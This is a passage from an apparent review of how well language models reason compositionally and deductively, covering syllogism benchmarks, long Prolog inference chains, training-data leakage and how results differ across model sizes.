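|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 70.6% | 57.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash can't have relied on how plausible the conclusions were, since it did almost as well when plausibility suggested the wrong answer. It also gave the same answer 99% of the time when Poddar and colleagues replaced ordinary nouns with invented ones such as "blargs" and "zimons".

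*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) showed that a score can depend on which logic the marker assumes. Of the 24 forms of syllogism that are valid in traditional logic, only 15 are valid in modern logic without an added premise, because the other nine assume that the things under discussion exist. For example, if all unicorns are hairy animals, it follows in traditional logic that some hairy animals are unicorns, but in modern logic this also requires the premise that unicorns exist.

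On every item, in English and Chinese, GPT-5 accepted the 15 forms that are valid by the modern standard and rejected the nine that are valid only by the traditional one. It therefore scored 100% by the modern standard and 62.5% by the traditional one. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, accepted practically everything, so it had the reverse result and would have ranked above GPT-5 under a traditional answer key. Gemini 3 Pro Preview seemed to switch between standards. On English syllogisms, it scored 99% by modern logic when the things described existed and 64% when they didn't.

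GPT-5 did less well in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), which used 256 syllogisms in four wordings. The model had to decide whether a set of statements could all be true together and, if so, draw a diagram. It got every decision right in only one wording, where long strings of random symbols replaced the nouns. The two tests used different tasks, but together their results suggest that even a perfect score can depend on the wording and the task.

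#### Long chains

Frontier models have more trouble when they must apply simple rules many times. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) generated 2,400 problems in the logic-programming language Prolog. In a typical rule, p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X and s holds of X. The model must work backwards from a query through the rules until it reaches known facts. Only one rule leads to each conclusion, so the model never has to choose between rules.

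The team tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All were close to perfect on short chains, but most fell towards the 50% accuracy expected by chance once chains were more than 10 steps deep. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 to depth 12, after which its accuracy fell sharply. GPT-5.5 did best, but its accuracy had dropped to 67% by depth 20.

Deeper problems also had longer programs, so the team asked four open models about chains of different depths within the same program. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% for stated facts to 68.3% for chains 10 steps deep. The same models had found stated facts 99% of the time in short programs, so both depth and length made the problems harder.

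Several models answered "unprovable" more often as the chains grew longer. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of 100 unprovable ones. Only 11% of its explanations for those correct rejections identified the missing fact. It would have scored 91% on a test made up only of unprovable queries, just as a model can do well on some of SETI's harder settings by always answering "not entailed".

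The models' answers were limited to between 64,000 and 82,000 tokens, and the two Qwen3.5 models often reached their limit. A higher limit might have raised some scores. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest of these problems in half a second, so a model that could call one would only need to pass it the problem. A high score would then reflect the whole system, as with the recursive harness.

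### Why are high scores from very large models hard to interpret?

To test a model on unseen combinations, researchers need to know what it has seen. With BERT or T5, they could at least search most of the pretraining text. Developers of frontier models don't usually publish their pretraining text, and *CompoST* (2025), a test of systematicity in turning questions into database queries, calls finding out what such models saw "notoriously hard if at all possible". Xu and colleagues call it combination leakage when a model has already seen test combinations in pretraining, and argue that growing training sets have made the problem impossible to ignore.

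SETI is especially likely to overlap with training data, because its sentence pairs come from SICK, which has been public since 2014, and SETI itself appeared in 2023. A frontier model that labelled every composite correctly might have chained the two steps, or its training might have included the sentences, their labels or Fu and Frank's description of the rules. Syllogisms have the same weakness, because logic textbooks have listed the valid forms for centuries. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can apply the rules consistently, but not that it could work out a rule absent from its training data.

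Dhar and colleagues consider splits like those in SCAN and COGS a poor fit for modern pretrained models, because much of the English in them probably appears in the pretraining data. Yanaka and Yamamoto accept a looser definition of systematicity, which only requires test sentences to contain word combinations that don't appear in the prompt's examples.

Randomly generated problems guard better against memorisation. A model can't have memorised the answer to a Prolog program that didn't exist when it was trained, although it will have seen many similar rules. One could update SETI by inventing verbs, stating in the prompt which are veridical, and pairing them with new sentences.

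Leakage usually makes a test easier, so low scores are still informative unless the format, answer key or length limit caused them. GPT-5.5's decline on deep chains is therefore easier to interpret than GPT-5's success on syllogisms.

### Do the failures of smaller models carry over to stronger ones?

Much of the recent evidence of failure comes from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. These include Fu and Liu's two models and the Llama-2-7B that labelled about half of the withheld composites correctly in Fu and Frank's three-label study. Such models are practical to fine-tune, and researchers can inspect their internal vectors, but they are a poor guide to the strongest systems. On Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing only the Llama model might have suggested that language models can barely combine two premises.

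GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.5% on the same syllogisms, while Llama 3.3 70B, with more than three times as many parameters, scored 69.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Zang and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-8B. The ordinary version gave a consistent answer across all English examples about existing things for one of the 24 forms. The version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did so for 18, and its accuracy by the modern standard was 97.7%, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary version. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step produced only part of this change.

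So a failure at 8 billion parameters may depend on how the model was trained, and another model of the same size may not share it. The Prolog results weaken the opposite inference, that larger models no longer have the problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are far stronger than the models in SETI, and both were almost perfect on short chains but less accurate on longer ones. Newer models have since replaced them at the frontier, and these results can't show where, or whether, the newer models would fail.
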